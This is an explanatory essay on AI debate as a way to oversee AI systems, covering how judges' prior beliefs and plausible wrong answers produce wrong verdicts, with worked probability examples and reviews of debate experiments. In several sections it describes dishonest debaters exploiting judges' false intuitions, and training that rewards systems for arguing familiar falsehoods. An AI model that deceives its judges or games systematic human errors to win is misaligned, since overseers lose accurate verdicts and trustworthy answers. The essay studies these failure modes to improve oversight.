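# Plausible wrong answers and judges' prior beliefs in AI debate

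## What does it mean for a judge's prior belief to decide a debate?

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer for themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge, a person or a weaker AI model, chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

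The proposal for debate started from a limit on how people train AI systems. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For harder tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person can't perform the behaviour but can recognise it. For still harder tasks, the flaw in a bad answer is too subtle for a person to spot. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the first system's reply. Debate lets the two systems continue this exchange until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to check.

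Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt certain about Bali before remembering the passport, and certain about Alaska before hearing of the faster service. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels sure, until the losing side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. This method needs a judge who can be persuaded by a good argument.

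The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a debater insists that a photograph of a cat shows a dog. When the opponent points to the cat's green eye, the liar has to call it a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no other green around it. Each lie needs another to support it, and the honest debater has to refute only one. If the claim holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting. Soon afterwards, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* whether it holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

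Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for debate, though only as an analogy. They replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs true or false. In a two-step debate, one side picks a statement x to make H output "true", and the other picks a reply y to make it output "false". The first side wins if some x exists for which H(q, x, y) is true whatever y the opponent picks. Each further round adds another such layer. With enough rounds, perfect debaters can lead a suitable H to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. But the proof assumes that H performs the last check correctly. If a human judge has a false belief about the point being checked, perfect play by the debaters does not guarantee a correct verdict.

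### From first speech to verdict

In the original proposal, each system picks its own answer, and both may pick the true one. Experimenters usually assign the answers, because they want to count how often the correct side wins. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned answers to questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, and began by writing down a probability for each. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns.

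Each debater had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation, which the software highlighted as genuine. On each turn the judge could question the debaters, gave new probabilities, and chose whether to continue. The final probabilities were the verdict. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who ended at 50% scored −1, and a judge who was certain and right scored 0.

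Consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, has one expert instead of two debaters. The expert argues for one of two answers, chosen at random, and so argues for the right one half the time. The judge still sees both answers and can question the expert over many rounds. Rahman and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that the random choice keeps the comparison fair, because a debate also has one side arguing for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. The random choice also makes consultancy a harsh test. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to train it to produce outputs they rate highly.

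In debate experiments, information asymmetry means that the debaters can see a source that the judge cannot. This design stands in for a future in which AI systems know far more than their supervisors.

A judge's prior is the probability they give to an answer before reading any arguments. The distractor is the incorrect answer offered beside the correct one. A distractor is plausible if the judge, without evidence, would think it at least as likely as the correct answer. If the judge's prior favours the distractor, the question is counterintuitive. Both labels depend on the judge, so a physics question can be counterintuitive for a layperson and routine for an engineer.

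Researchers have measured or assigned priors in several ways. Michael and colleagues asked judges for theirs before the first speech. Rahman and colleagues grouped people by what they already believed about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) wrote a belief into the instructions of some language-model judges and told them to weigh only that belief and the arguments. An assigned belief is easy to control, but it may not affect a judge in the same way as a belief the judge really holds.

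### A debate that the natural guess wins

In an invented crime story, a lighthouse keeper puts out his lamp during a storm, and a judge who has not read the story must say why. The correct answer is that he wanted to save a ship. A sandbank had shifted, and the light now led ships onto it. The distractor is that he wanted to wreck the ship for its cargo. Lighthouses keep ships safe, so a keeper who puts out the lamp presumably means harm. Before the debate, the judge therefore gives the distractor a 70% probability.

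The honest debater opens by quoting a letter in which a harbour pilot warns the keeper that the channel has moved. The dishonest debater quotes a line about the keeper's debts to a salvage merchant. The judge asks whether the keeper read the letter before the storm. The honest debater says he did and quotes the scene. The dishonest debater accepts this and quotes the next line, in which the keeper burns the letter. The honest debater explains that the keeper burned it to protect the pilot, who had written without permission. The judge thinks this sounds like a convenient excuse, and lowers the probability of the wrecking only to 60%.

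The verdict is wrong, although every quotation was genuine and the debate moved the judge towards the truth. Without the penalty for extra rounds, Michael and colleagues' rule would give this judge about −1.32, up from −1.74 for their first guess. Counting only right and wrong verdicts would show no improvement. Had the judge started at 50% and given the evidence the same weight, they would have ended at about 61% for the rescue. A prior decides a debate when changing only the judge's starting point, with the same transcript, changes which answer wins.

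Starting at 70% was reasonable, since most people who put out a lighthouse lamp in a storm probably mean harm. Dismissing the explanation about the pilot was more suspect. Psychologists call it belief bias when people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether the argument is sound. Irving and colleagues raised this worry when they asked whether any reply would work if a debater opened with a false statement that the judge already believed. They pointed out that a debate follows a single line of argument, and that the honest side's case may use premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

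### How a prior gets into the verdict

The judge's 70% is a belief about the question itself, which is the easiest kind to measure because an experimenter can ask for it before the debate starts. In a mild real example, one of Michael and colleagues' judges had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the distractor was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. Before reading any argument, the judge gave the scapegoat answer 60% because it seemed more like a government tactic.

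General assumptions are harder to detect because they affect the judge's view only when the judge interprets evidence. In the lighthouse debate, the judge assumes that people burn letters to hide their own guilt. Asking about the lamp beforehand wouldn't reveal that assumption. In a consultancy on "The Cool War", the expert argued for the distractor and drew on the real history of the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet alliance with Cuba. The judge started at 50% and finished at 60% for the wrong answer. The history doesn't fully explain this shift, because the expert also had a strong line from the story, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States". But a reader who has the Cold War in mind will more readily take that line at face value than as a spy's patter. An opening probability of 50% therefore doesn't show that a judge brings no relevant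 beliefs to the debate.

Judges also have expectations about genre. A reader who knows the lighthouse tale is a crime story may look for a villain and settle on the keeper with the debts. Another may think the obvious culprit in such stories is usually innocent, and so favour the rescue. In a human debate on the same Pashkov question, the judge ended at 99% for the correct answer, explaining that the honest side's evidence came later in the story and that the scapegoating felt like the "end twist". Expecting a twist favoured the correct answer here, but would have favoured the wrong one in a story without a twist.

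Judges can also guess at an answer by thinking about the person who wrote the question. One question about a story named "Muck Man" asked for the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body has been regrown to suit life on another planet. One judge thought superhuman powers were the more likely answer in general, but leaned slightly towards efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, which was correct, because it seemed too clever for a question writer to have invented as a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues had told their judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, so this reasoning was allowed. However, it would not help a judge whose question came from a real problem and had no question writer.

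Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand because they were interesting. The transcripts show that each kind of belief appears in judges' reasoning, but not how often.

### Why errors in one direction matter for training

A wrong verdict lowers measured accuracy in an experiment, but it does more damage in training, where the verdict is the reward. Irving and colleagues want to train debaters by self-play, the method used to train the strongest Go programs. In self-play, a system plays against itself many times and shifts towards whatever wins.

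Suppose judges get one verdict in five wrong at random. Honest debaters still win 80% of the time, so over thousands of debates, training rewards honesty more than lying. Now suppose judges err only on counterintuitive questions, where they side with the distractor six times in ten. If one question in ten is counterintuitive, these judges are wrong only 6% of the time. But on those questions a system wins more often by arguing for the distractor, and further training reinforces doing so.

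Adding judges does not help if they share the mistaken belief. The majority of eleven independent judges is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows this concentration on a small scale. The judge was an image classifier recognising a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. Its mistakes were scattered across the digits when the pixels were random, but when one of two debaters chose pixels to mislead it, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was especially easy. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the gap that rules out an 8. The result is therefore weak evidence about human beliefs, but it does show that a debater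 trying to win will find the mistakes a judge reliably makes.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats robustness to systematic error as a separate requirement from handling noise, which enough samples of human judgment can overcome. This distinction also matters for deployment. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out an argument that a debate-trained system would be safe to use. One step is that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, and another is that it gives correct answers most of the time. If judges reward a familiar falsehood, a system can play the game very well and still give the wrong answer. An opponent may not be there to object, because in Irving and colleagues' design the debate can stop after training as soon as the system has stated its answer.

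Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They argued that a biased judge who adjusts once someone reveals the bias could still produce unbiased debates, while a judge with too much confirmation bias would reward misleading evidence and refuse to listen to criticism of it. They suspected that debate amplifies a judge's strengths or weaknesses, so that it works above some threshold of ability and fails below it, though they called this only an intuition. They proposed testing human judges in all-human debates on questions with plausible false answers and, where possible, known biases.

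Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe the ideal judge as having neutral priors. Michael and colleagues came close to that ideal by using obscure fiction. In 91% of their debates, the judge's prior was between 45% and 55%. They say their experiment did not test strong preexisting views, among other things.

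## How does a prior belief turn into a wrong verdict?

A judge can reach a wrong verdict by starting from a wrong belief and reasoning well, or by reasoning badly about what the debaters say. The lighthouse judge, who put the probability of the wrecking at 70% before the debate and 60% after it, might have done either. A simple probability calculation distinguishes the two causes and shows how much each can contribute to a wrong verdict.

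### Adding the debate to the prior

A judge who gives an answer a probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 on it. Evidence multiplies the odds. If a quotation is twice as likely to turn up when the answer is true as when it is false, a judge who reads it should double the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the debate = log-odds before the debate + evidence from the debate

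With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has log-odds of 1.39 and 20% has log-odds of −1.39. The judge picks whichever answer ends with log-odds above 0. The lighthouse debate moved the judge's log-odds on the rescue from −0.85 to −0.41, a shift of 0.44 towards the truth, but the honest debater needed a shift of more than 0.85 to win.

Suppose the evidence varies from debate to debate, following a normal distribution with a mean of 1 in favour of the truth and a variance of 2. An average debate then takes an undecided judge from 50% to 73% confidence in the correct answer. But in about a quarter of debates, the evidence as a whole favours the distractor, because the honest side argued poorly or the source contained misleading passages.

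The variance of 2 follows from assuming that the judge reads the evidence correctly. If the first answer is true, evidence of size e has a probability density proportional to exp(−(e − 1)²/4). If the second answer is true, the mean is −1 and the density is proportional to exp(−(e + 1)²/4). Dividing the first density by the second gives exp(e), whose logarithm is e, so a judge who adds e to the log-odds weights the debate correctly. With a mean of 1, this is true only if the variance is 2.

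Judges who read the same debates and weigh the evidence perfectly still differ in accuracy if their priors differ. A judge with a neutral prior is right whenever the evidence is above 0, which happens with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A judge who gives the true answer a prior probability of only 20% needs evidence above 1.39, which happens with probability Φ((1 − 1.39)/√2), or 39%. A judge who gives it 80% is wrong only if the evidence falls below −1.39, and so is right 95% of the time.

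In this example, the honest side wins most debates only if the judge gives the true answer at least a 27% probability beforehand. That threshold falls when debates supply more evidence. If a debate supplied four times as much, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, a judge who starts at 20% would be right 82% of the time instead of 39%. Extra rounds would have this effect only if they brought in new evidence, which repeating a quotation does not.

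The formula describes how a judge ought to combine a prior with evidence, and people only partly do so. In *Background beliefs in Bayesian inference*, Evans, Handley and colleagues ran five experiments in which people estimated probabilities in social situations. Their estimates were influenced by both the prior and the evidence, whether these came from people's own beliefs or from statistics the experimenters supplied. Earlier research had often found that people give too little weight to base rates (how common something is in general), so a judge can also err by relying too little on a good prior.

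### When a reasonable judge gets it wrong

A prior is calibrated if answers that the judge assigns an 80% probability turn out to be true about 80% of the time. Suppose a judge with a calibrated prior assigns the intuitive answer an 80% probability on every question. The intuitive answer is then correct on four questions in five, and the judge gets 95% of those right. The rest are counterintuitive, and the judge gets 39% of them right. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 39%, or about 84%, compared with 76% for a judge who ignored the prior and went by the debate alone.

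So using the prior is the better policy, even though it leads to errors on counterintuitive questions, where the prior is wrong. In this example, those questions make up a fifth of the total but account for 77% of the wrong verdicts. Any judge trying to be right as often as possible would make the same errors, because nothing identifies a counterintuitive question in advance. The judge might still seem stubborn to an observer who saw only the wrong verdicts.

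If the same judge is given a test set in which the intuitive answer is right only half the time, its accuracy drops to about 67%, the average of 95% and 39%, and it would do better to ignore its prior. A prior that was calibrated for ordinary questions is miscalibrated for this test. Researchers may have good reasons for building such a test. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had about half its judges start with the correct belief and half with the wrong one, which let its researchers measure persuasion in both directions. But accuracy in a balanced design understates how well the same judges would do on questions where their intuitions are usually right, and overstates how well they would do on questions where their intuitions fail more than half the time.

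A prior can be useful without being perfectly calibrated. With the numbers above, a judge who assigns the intuitive answer an 80% probability does better by using that prior as long as the intuitive answer is right more than about 65% of the time.

Judges may also have a prior about the AI system. Recchia and colleagues note that even highly trained judges may assume that a system is competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. In their first study, the answers came from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions, so trusting it was a fairly good policy. In a consultancy, the expert is right only half the time by design, so the same trust doesn't help the judge.

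A calibrated judge, who uses the prior, may give the most accurate answers and still be the wrong choice for rewarding debaters in training, because training reinforces whatever wins. On counterintuitive questions, this judge picks the honest side only 39% of the time. A judge who ignores the prior makes more mistakes overall but picks the honest side 76% of the time on every kind of question.

### Discounting evidence that contradicts the prior

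So far the judge has weighed the debate fairly. Suppose instead that the judge halves any evidence that contradicts the prior and takes the rest at full value. A judge who gives the true answer a 20% prior probability now needs evidence above 2.77 to reach the right verdict, twice as much as before. Accuracy on counterintuitive questions falls from 39% to about 10%.

| How the judge decides | Intuitive answer true | Intuitive answer false | Four in five intuitive | Half intuitive |
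|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prior, ignores the debate | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Follows the debate, ignores the prior | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Adds the debate to the prior | 95.4% | 39.2% | 84.2% | 67.3% |
| Adds them, but halves contrary evidence | 99.6% | 10.5% | 81.8% | 55.1% |

On the mix where four in five questions are intuitive, halving the weight of contrary evidence lowers the judge's accuracy by only about two percentage points, which someone who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss. The biased judge is still right more often than the prior alone, 82% to 80%, so the debate would appear to be helping, even though the judge gets nine in ten counterintuitive questions wrong.

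We can't tell from wrong verdicts alone whether a judge discounts evidence or simply began too confident, because halving contrary evidence has the same effect on the verdict as doubling the prior log-odds. For example, a judge who starts at 4 to 1 and halves contrary evidence gives the same verdict in every debate as a fair judge who starts at 16 to 1, or 94%. The two judges report different probabilities, so it helps to ask for a probability both before and after the debate.

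The lighthouse judge could have been discounting the evidence. If the letter and the explanation about the pilot deserved twice the weight the judge gave them, a fair judge would have ended at 51% for the rescue and reached the right verdict.

### Belief bias in simple logic problems

The clearest evidence that people judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusions comes from tasks in which prior beliefs should play no role. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 undergraduates four passages of about 80 words each, written like pieces on current affairs. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and decide whether a conclusion necessarily followed.

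In one valid argument, the premises were that cigarettes are never cheap and that some addictive things are cheap, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gave another valid argument, but hardly anyone believes its conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive. The invalid arguments used the same premises with the two terms in the conclusion reversed. Whether cigarettes are addictive does not affect whether either conclusion follows from its premises.

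| Share of students who accepted the conclusion | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed logically. Their answers were correct 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% of the time when the two conflicted. The percentages are rough because there were only 24 students, but two further experiments showed the same pattern. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports a similar effect in language models given the same kind of problem.

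Logic still mattered a good deal when the conclusion was unbelievable. The students accepted 46% of the valid arguments for such conclusions and only 8% of the invalid ones. Their main error was missing bad arguments for conclusions they already believed. This error differs from halving contrary evidence, though it can produce the same verdict. Suppose a fair reader would score the honest side's arguments at 3 and the dishonest side's at 1. The difference of 2 raises a judge's probability for the true answer from 20% to 65%. A judge who misses a flaw and scores the dishonest side at 2 reaches only 40%, even after scoring the honest side at 3.

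Psychologists disagree about why prior beliefs distort reasoning. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen et al., 2018) sets out the main accounts. On the selective-scrutiny account, people accept believable conclusions without checking and reason carefully only about unbelievable ones. On the mental-model account, people picture a situation in which the premises hold, and search for a counterexample only if they dislike the conclusion. If either account is right, an opposing debater could do the checking that the judge skips. Debate looks less promising on the misinterpreted-necessity account, which holds that people fall back on their beliefs when the premises are consistent with a conclusion but do not force it. Quotations from a story almost never force a conclusion about a character's motives, so on this account judges in most debates could still rely heavily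 on their prior beliefs.

Evans, Barston and Pollard also asked the students to explain their answers. In some explanations the students reasoned from the premises, and in those cases belief bias was small but still present. Other explanations looked like justifications for a decision the student had already made. A debate judge's written reasons may be of either kind, so a judge who cites the evidence may not have based the verdict on it.

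### Opposing camps and the same evidence

Debate judges weigh evidence about facts, and the classic experiment on how prior beliefs bias that task is in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers gave 48 undergraduates, some for capital punishment and some against, two supposed studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one supporting the student's view and one opposing it. Both groups found the results and procedures of the study that supported their view more convincing. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, meaning that people accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically.

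They also predicted that mixed evidence would drive the two camps further apart. The halving rule shows how this could happen. Suppose one person puts the probability of deterrence at 80% and another puts it at 20%, and both read two studies of equal strength, each worth 1, that point in opposite directions. Fair readers wouldn't change their minds. But if each person gives the unwelcome study half its weight, the believer gains 1 and loses 0.5, ending at 87%, and the doubter ends at 13%.

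Later work supports the finding of biased ratings better than the finding of polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues. They also found polarization in people's self-reported attitude changes on capital punishment. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that a shift from a moderate to a more extreme view is a "real but infrequent" result of reading mixed evidence. Some apparent polarization came from people who started out neutral and moved to a moderate view.

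Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, followed the 1979 procedure in one of three large survey experiments, but had some people read two studies on the same side and others read one on each. With adjustments for people's earlier views and backgrounds, each study finding that the death penalty deters crime raised liberals' belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Each study finding the opposite lowered conservatives' belief by about 0.5 points. Neither group moved further on evidence that suited it than on this unwelcome evidence. The results count against the idea that contrary evidence usually backfires, but they don't prove that people weighed the evidence fairly, because there were only 121 conservatives and people who already lean one way have less room to move further that way.

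This is fairly good news for debate, because a judge who discounts contrary evidence still moves towards the truth when the honest side argues well, and will reach it given enough evidence. In the example with a mean of 4, even the judge who starts at 20% and halves contrary evidence is right 67% of the time. A judge who moved away from contrary evidence would be wrong more often as the honest debater's arguments improved.

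### Evidence as part of a story

The log-odds sum gives each piece of evidence a fixed weight. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, psychologists who studied jurors in the 1980s and 1990s, thought jurors work differently. In their story model, a juror builds an account of what happened from the testimony, knowledge of similar events, and a general sense of what a complete story needs, such as a motive that leads to an action. The juror then chooses the verdict that best fits the story. A story is more convincing if it covers more of the evidence and is coherent. In one of their experiments, mock jurors favoured a side more when its evidence followed the order of events than when it came witness by witness.

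On this view, a prior sets the judge's starting point and also shapes how the judge interprets later evidence. The lighthouse judge already has a story in which a man in debt wrecks a ship, and in that story the burned letter is destroyed evidence. In the other story, burning the letter shows loyalty to the pilot. How much weight the judge gives the letter depends on which story the judge is building when it appears, so a debater who answers one point at a time may leave that story intact. This idea applies especially well to debates about fiction and people's motives, and probably less well to factual questions such as the boiling point of a compound.

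Jurors can also misjudge evidence without favouring either side. *Prior beliefs about the evidentiary weight of crime scene data* predicted people's ratings of guilt using a Bayesian model of how they weigh individual pieces of evidence, and found that people had trouble telling better evidence from worse. A judge with this problem learns less from a debate, so the verdict depends more on the judge's prior belief.

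### Political arguments and online debates

Political arguments are closer to what a debate judge reads than syllogisms are. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments on political arguments by Deans-Browne and Singmann. Participants rated how true they found political claims, for example that abortion should be legal in the United States, and then rated the quality of arguments about those claims. Good arguments offered statistical or causal evidence, and bad ones relied on circular reasoning or on appeals to authority, popularity or tradition. In the first experiment, an argument's agreement with the participant's beliefs affected its rating roughly three times as much as its actual quality did.

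Asking debate judges for their prior beliefs might make them commit to those beliefs, and so create some of the bias that the researcher wants to measure. In the second experiment, half the participants therefore rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order did not seem to affect the ratings, though rating a paragraph is a much smaller commitment than following a debate for several rounds.

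*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment in which 152 people in the United States rated eight 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Each step on a seven-point scale of belief in the claim changed the rating by about 0.325 points. Over the six steps from "extremely false" to "extremely true", that adds up to 1.95 points, more than the 1.45-point gap between good arguments and appeals to authority. But the ratings of two people one step either side of neutral would differ by only 0.65 points, less than the 0.79-point gap between a good argument and one that contradicted itself halfway through. For judges with mild views, quality may well matter more than belief.

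Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that disagreeing with a conclusion changed the gap between readers' ratings of good and bad arguments. If people discounted contrary arguments in proportion to their strength, as the halving rule assumes, the gap should have been narrower for readers who disagreed. The ratings look more as if readers applied a fixed penalty to arguments whose conclusions they disagreed with. In the log-odds formula, a fixed penalty would act like a more extreme prior, and a better argument would keep its full advantage over a worse one. But ratings on a six-point scale don't translate neatly into log-odds, so this is only a hint.

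Evidence from real debates between people is less controlled. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates from the website debate.org, with almost 200,000 votes by readers. They took political debates between a liberal and a conservative, and tried to predict which side each liberal or conservative voter would give more points. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 51% of the time. Predictions based only on which debater shared the voter's ideology were right 80.4% of the time. Predictions based only on features of the language, such as rhetorical questions, politeness and signs of citing evidence, had an accuracy of 59.6%, and combining ideology with language raised accuracy to 81.8%.

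These numbers make arguments seem to matter less than they do. A model that uses only the debate's language makes the same prediction for every voter in a debate, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 75.35% on this data. Counting rhetorical questions is also a crude way to measure an argument's quality. And voters could see the debaters' profiles, so some may have voted for a political ally instead of judging the arguments. Voters would have no such reason to favor an AI debater with no known politics.

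Durmus and Cardie also looked at debates about religion, counting only voters who changed their stance. Shared religious ideology predicted which side had persuaded them 65.4% of the time, and two simple language features did just as well. The contrast with the political votes may be partly because this sample included only people who had changed their minds. These are the people a debate has to persuade when the judge's prior is wrong.

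### Can it be rational to rate contrary evidence as weaker?

People who mark down evidence they disagree with have a serious defence, because a surprising claim is evidence about the person who makes it. If a stranger reports that the moon landing took place in 1975, most listeners will rightly conclude that the stranger is unreliable.

Suppose two judges think a witness is equally likely to be well informed or guessing. A well-informed witness is right 90% of the time, and a guessing one 50%. The witness says that answer A is true. A judge who already thought A was 20% likely should lower the chance that the witness is well informed from 50% to 34%, while one who thought A was 80% likely should raise it to 60%. Both judges can therefore reason correctly and still disagree about the quality of the same testimony.

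But the defence covers only the rating of the witness, not the weight of the testimony. The witness says A is true with probability 0.7 if A is true (the average of 90% and 50%) and 0.3 if A is false. The testimony should therefore multiply both judges' odds on A by 7/3, taking one from 20% to 37% and the other from 80% to 90%. This calculation already includes the doubts about the witness. A judge who lowers the rating and then gives the testimony less weight than 7/3 has counted the prior twice, and the halving rule has the same fault.

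Two judges can still reasonably weigh the same evidence differently if they hold different beliefs about something other than the answer. A judge who believes that people burn letters to hide their own guilt should count the burned letter against the lighthouse keeper, but a judge who knows that pilots were often dismissed for unauthorised warnings should not. If the general belief is false, a judge may reason correctly from it and still reach the wrong verdict. The honest debater would then do better to challenge that belief than to quote more of the story.

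This defence weakens the evidence from experiments that only collected ratings. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that advanced science students and practising scientists judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found the same pattern when 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration. A perfectly rational reader might produce both results, as well as the ratings of the death-penalty studies. The errors on the logic problems are much harder to excuse, because the students were told to accept every premise and judge only what followed.

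In the third experiment that Hedrih describes, each topic had two versions, which used essentially the same conflicting sentences in a different order to support opposite political conclusions. Left-leaning readers preferred the version with the left-leaning conclusion, and right-leaning readers preferred the other. Because the versions shared their text, a difference in evidence can't explain these preferences. The preferences could still be rational, though, since readers who already found one side's sentences stronger would also think those sentences supported the better conclusion.

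Researchers can catch double counting in a debate by showing the same transcript to judges with different priors. If the transcript raises neutral judges' confidence in the correct answer from 50% to 82%, judges who start at 20% and weigh the evidence fairly should finish at 53%, narrowly favoring the correct answer. Judges who give evidence against their prior half its proper weight would finish at 35%. A shortfall of that size would point to biased weighing, provided the judges had similar background beliefs about the debaters and the subject.

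## How are the wrong answers chosen, and how often do they mislead judges?

Every debate needs a wrong answer for one side to defend. In the lighthouse story, a judge would need little help from the honest debater to reject the claim that the keeper had forgotten what a lighthouse was for. Researchers therefore look for wrong answers that tempt people. They have mostly relied on people who know the source to identify them, although the judges have read none of it.

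### Hard questions about long stories

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY (Pang and colleagues, 2022), a set of multiple-choice questions about texts thousands of words long. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones. Five people tried each question with 45 seconds to look at the text, and three to five others tried it with no time limit. The hard subset, QuALITY-HARD, contains the questions that most of the 45-second readers got wrong.

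Michael and colleagues kept only the hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They also dropped questions that those readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context, since a debater could win those with a single quotation. The remaining questions should require careful reading to answer.

A question can get into QuALITY-HARD even if none of its wrong answers are tempting, because the skimmers may have learned too little to answer it. A reader who learned nothing in 45 seconds and guessed at random among the four answers would be wrong three times in four. If five readers did this, a majority would be wrong about 90% of the time.

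The way the distractor is chosen makes it somewhat more tempting. The untimed readers marked which wrong option they considered the best distractor, and Michael and colleagues used the option with the most votes. But these readers had the whole story in front of them and were predicting what would fool somebody else. They may have favoured answers that would confuse only someone who knows the story, such as one that names the right characters but gives the wrong motive. A judge who knows nothing about the characters has no reason to prefer such an answer.

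In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also paired the correct answer with the best distractor on QuALITY-HARD questions. People who saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly 60% of the time, and language models did so 48% of the time. On average, people found the distractor slightly less plausible than the correct answer, but they may have found it more plausible on many individual questions. For example, they would also average 60% if they were right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half.

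Debates between language models raised human accuracy to 88%, compared with 78% for consultancy. If the debate judges would have guessed as well as the unaided people did, 40% of them started on the wrong answer and 12% finished on one. At least 70% of the initially wrong judges must then have ended with the right answer (the correction rate), and at most 20% of the initially right judges can have ended with the wrong one (the reversal rate). For consultancy, the same arithmetic gives a correction rate of at least 45% and a reversal rate of at most 37%. These are only bounds, but they suggest that most wrong guesses on this material are easy to correct.

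In earlier debates on QuALITY, run in 2022, Parrish and colleagues first had each side argue once, then tried adding a single round of replies. According to Michael and colleagues, neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy. The judges could also look at the story for 90 seconds, and Michael and colleagues suspect that they learned more from skimming it than from the arguments, and so largely ignored the debaters. Skimming may also have given judges a first impression to defend. That impression could easily have been wrong, since most readers given 45 seconds with the story answer these questions incorrectly.

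Michael and colleagues also point to how short the debates were. A debater who faced at most one reply could risk a misleading claim, and the judge could not ask about it. In their own study, debates could always continue for another round.

### What went wrong in the lost debates

Michael and colleagues tagged each human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict with the factors that contributed to the error. They used the tag "misled by intuition" when the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition held by the judge. The tag applied to 29% of these debates and 24% of these consultancies.

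Those percentages are based on very few cases. Judges got about 24 of 154 human debates wrong, and about 25 of 96 human consultancies. All the percentages in the tally fit those error totals, so we can estimate the count behind each one. The table gives the most common causes, with the estimated counts in brackets.

| What contributed to the wrong verdict | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
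| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
| Dishonest debater played to a false intuition | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% (5) | 0% (0) |
| Judge misread the question | 17% (4) | 4% (1) |
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% (13) |

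A session could have several tags. Including the rarer causes, the wrong debates had about 58 tags, or 2.4 each, and the wrong consultancies had about 42, or 1.7 each. This heavier tagging may partly explain why the percentage for intuition was higher in debates. As a share of all sessions, errors involving intuition were rarer in debate, at about 1 debate in 22 compared with 1 consultancy in 16. With only 7 such debates and 6 such consultancies, we can't tell from either comparison whether debate protects judges from their intuitions.

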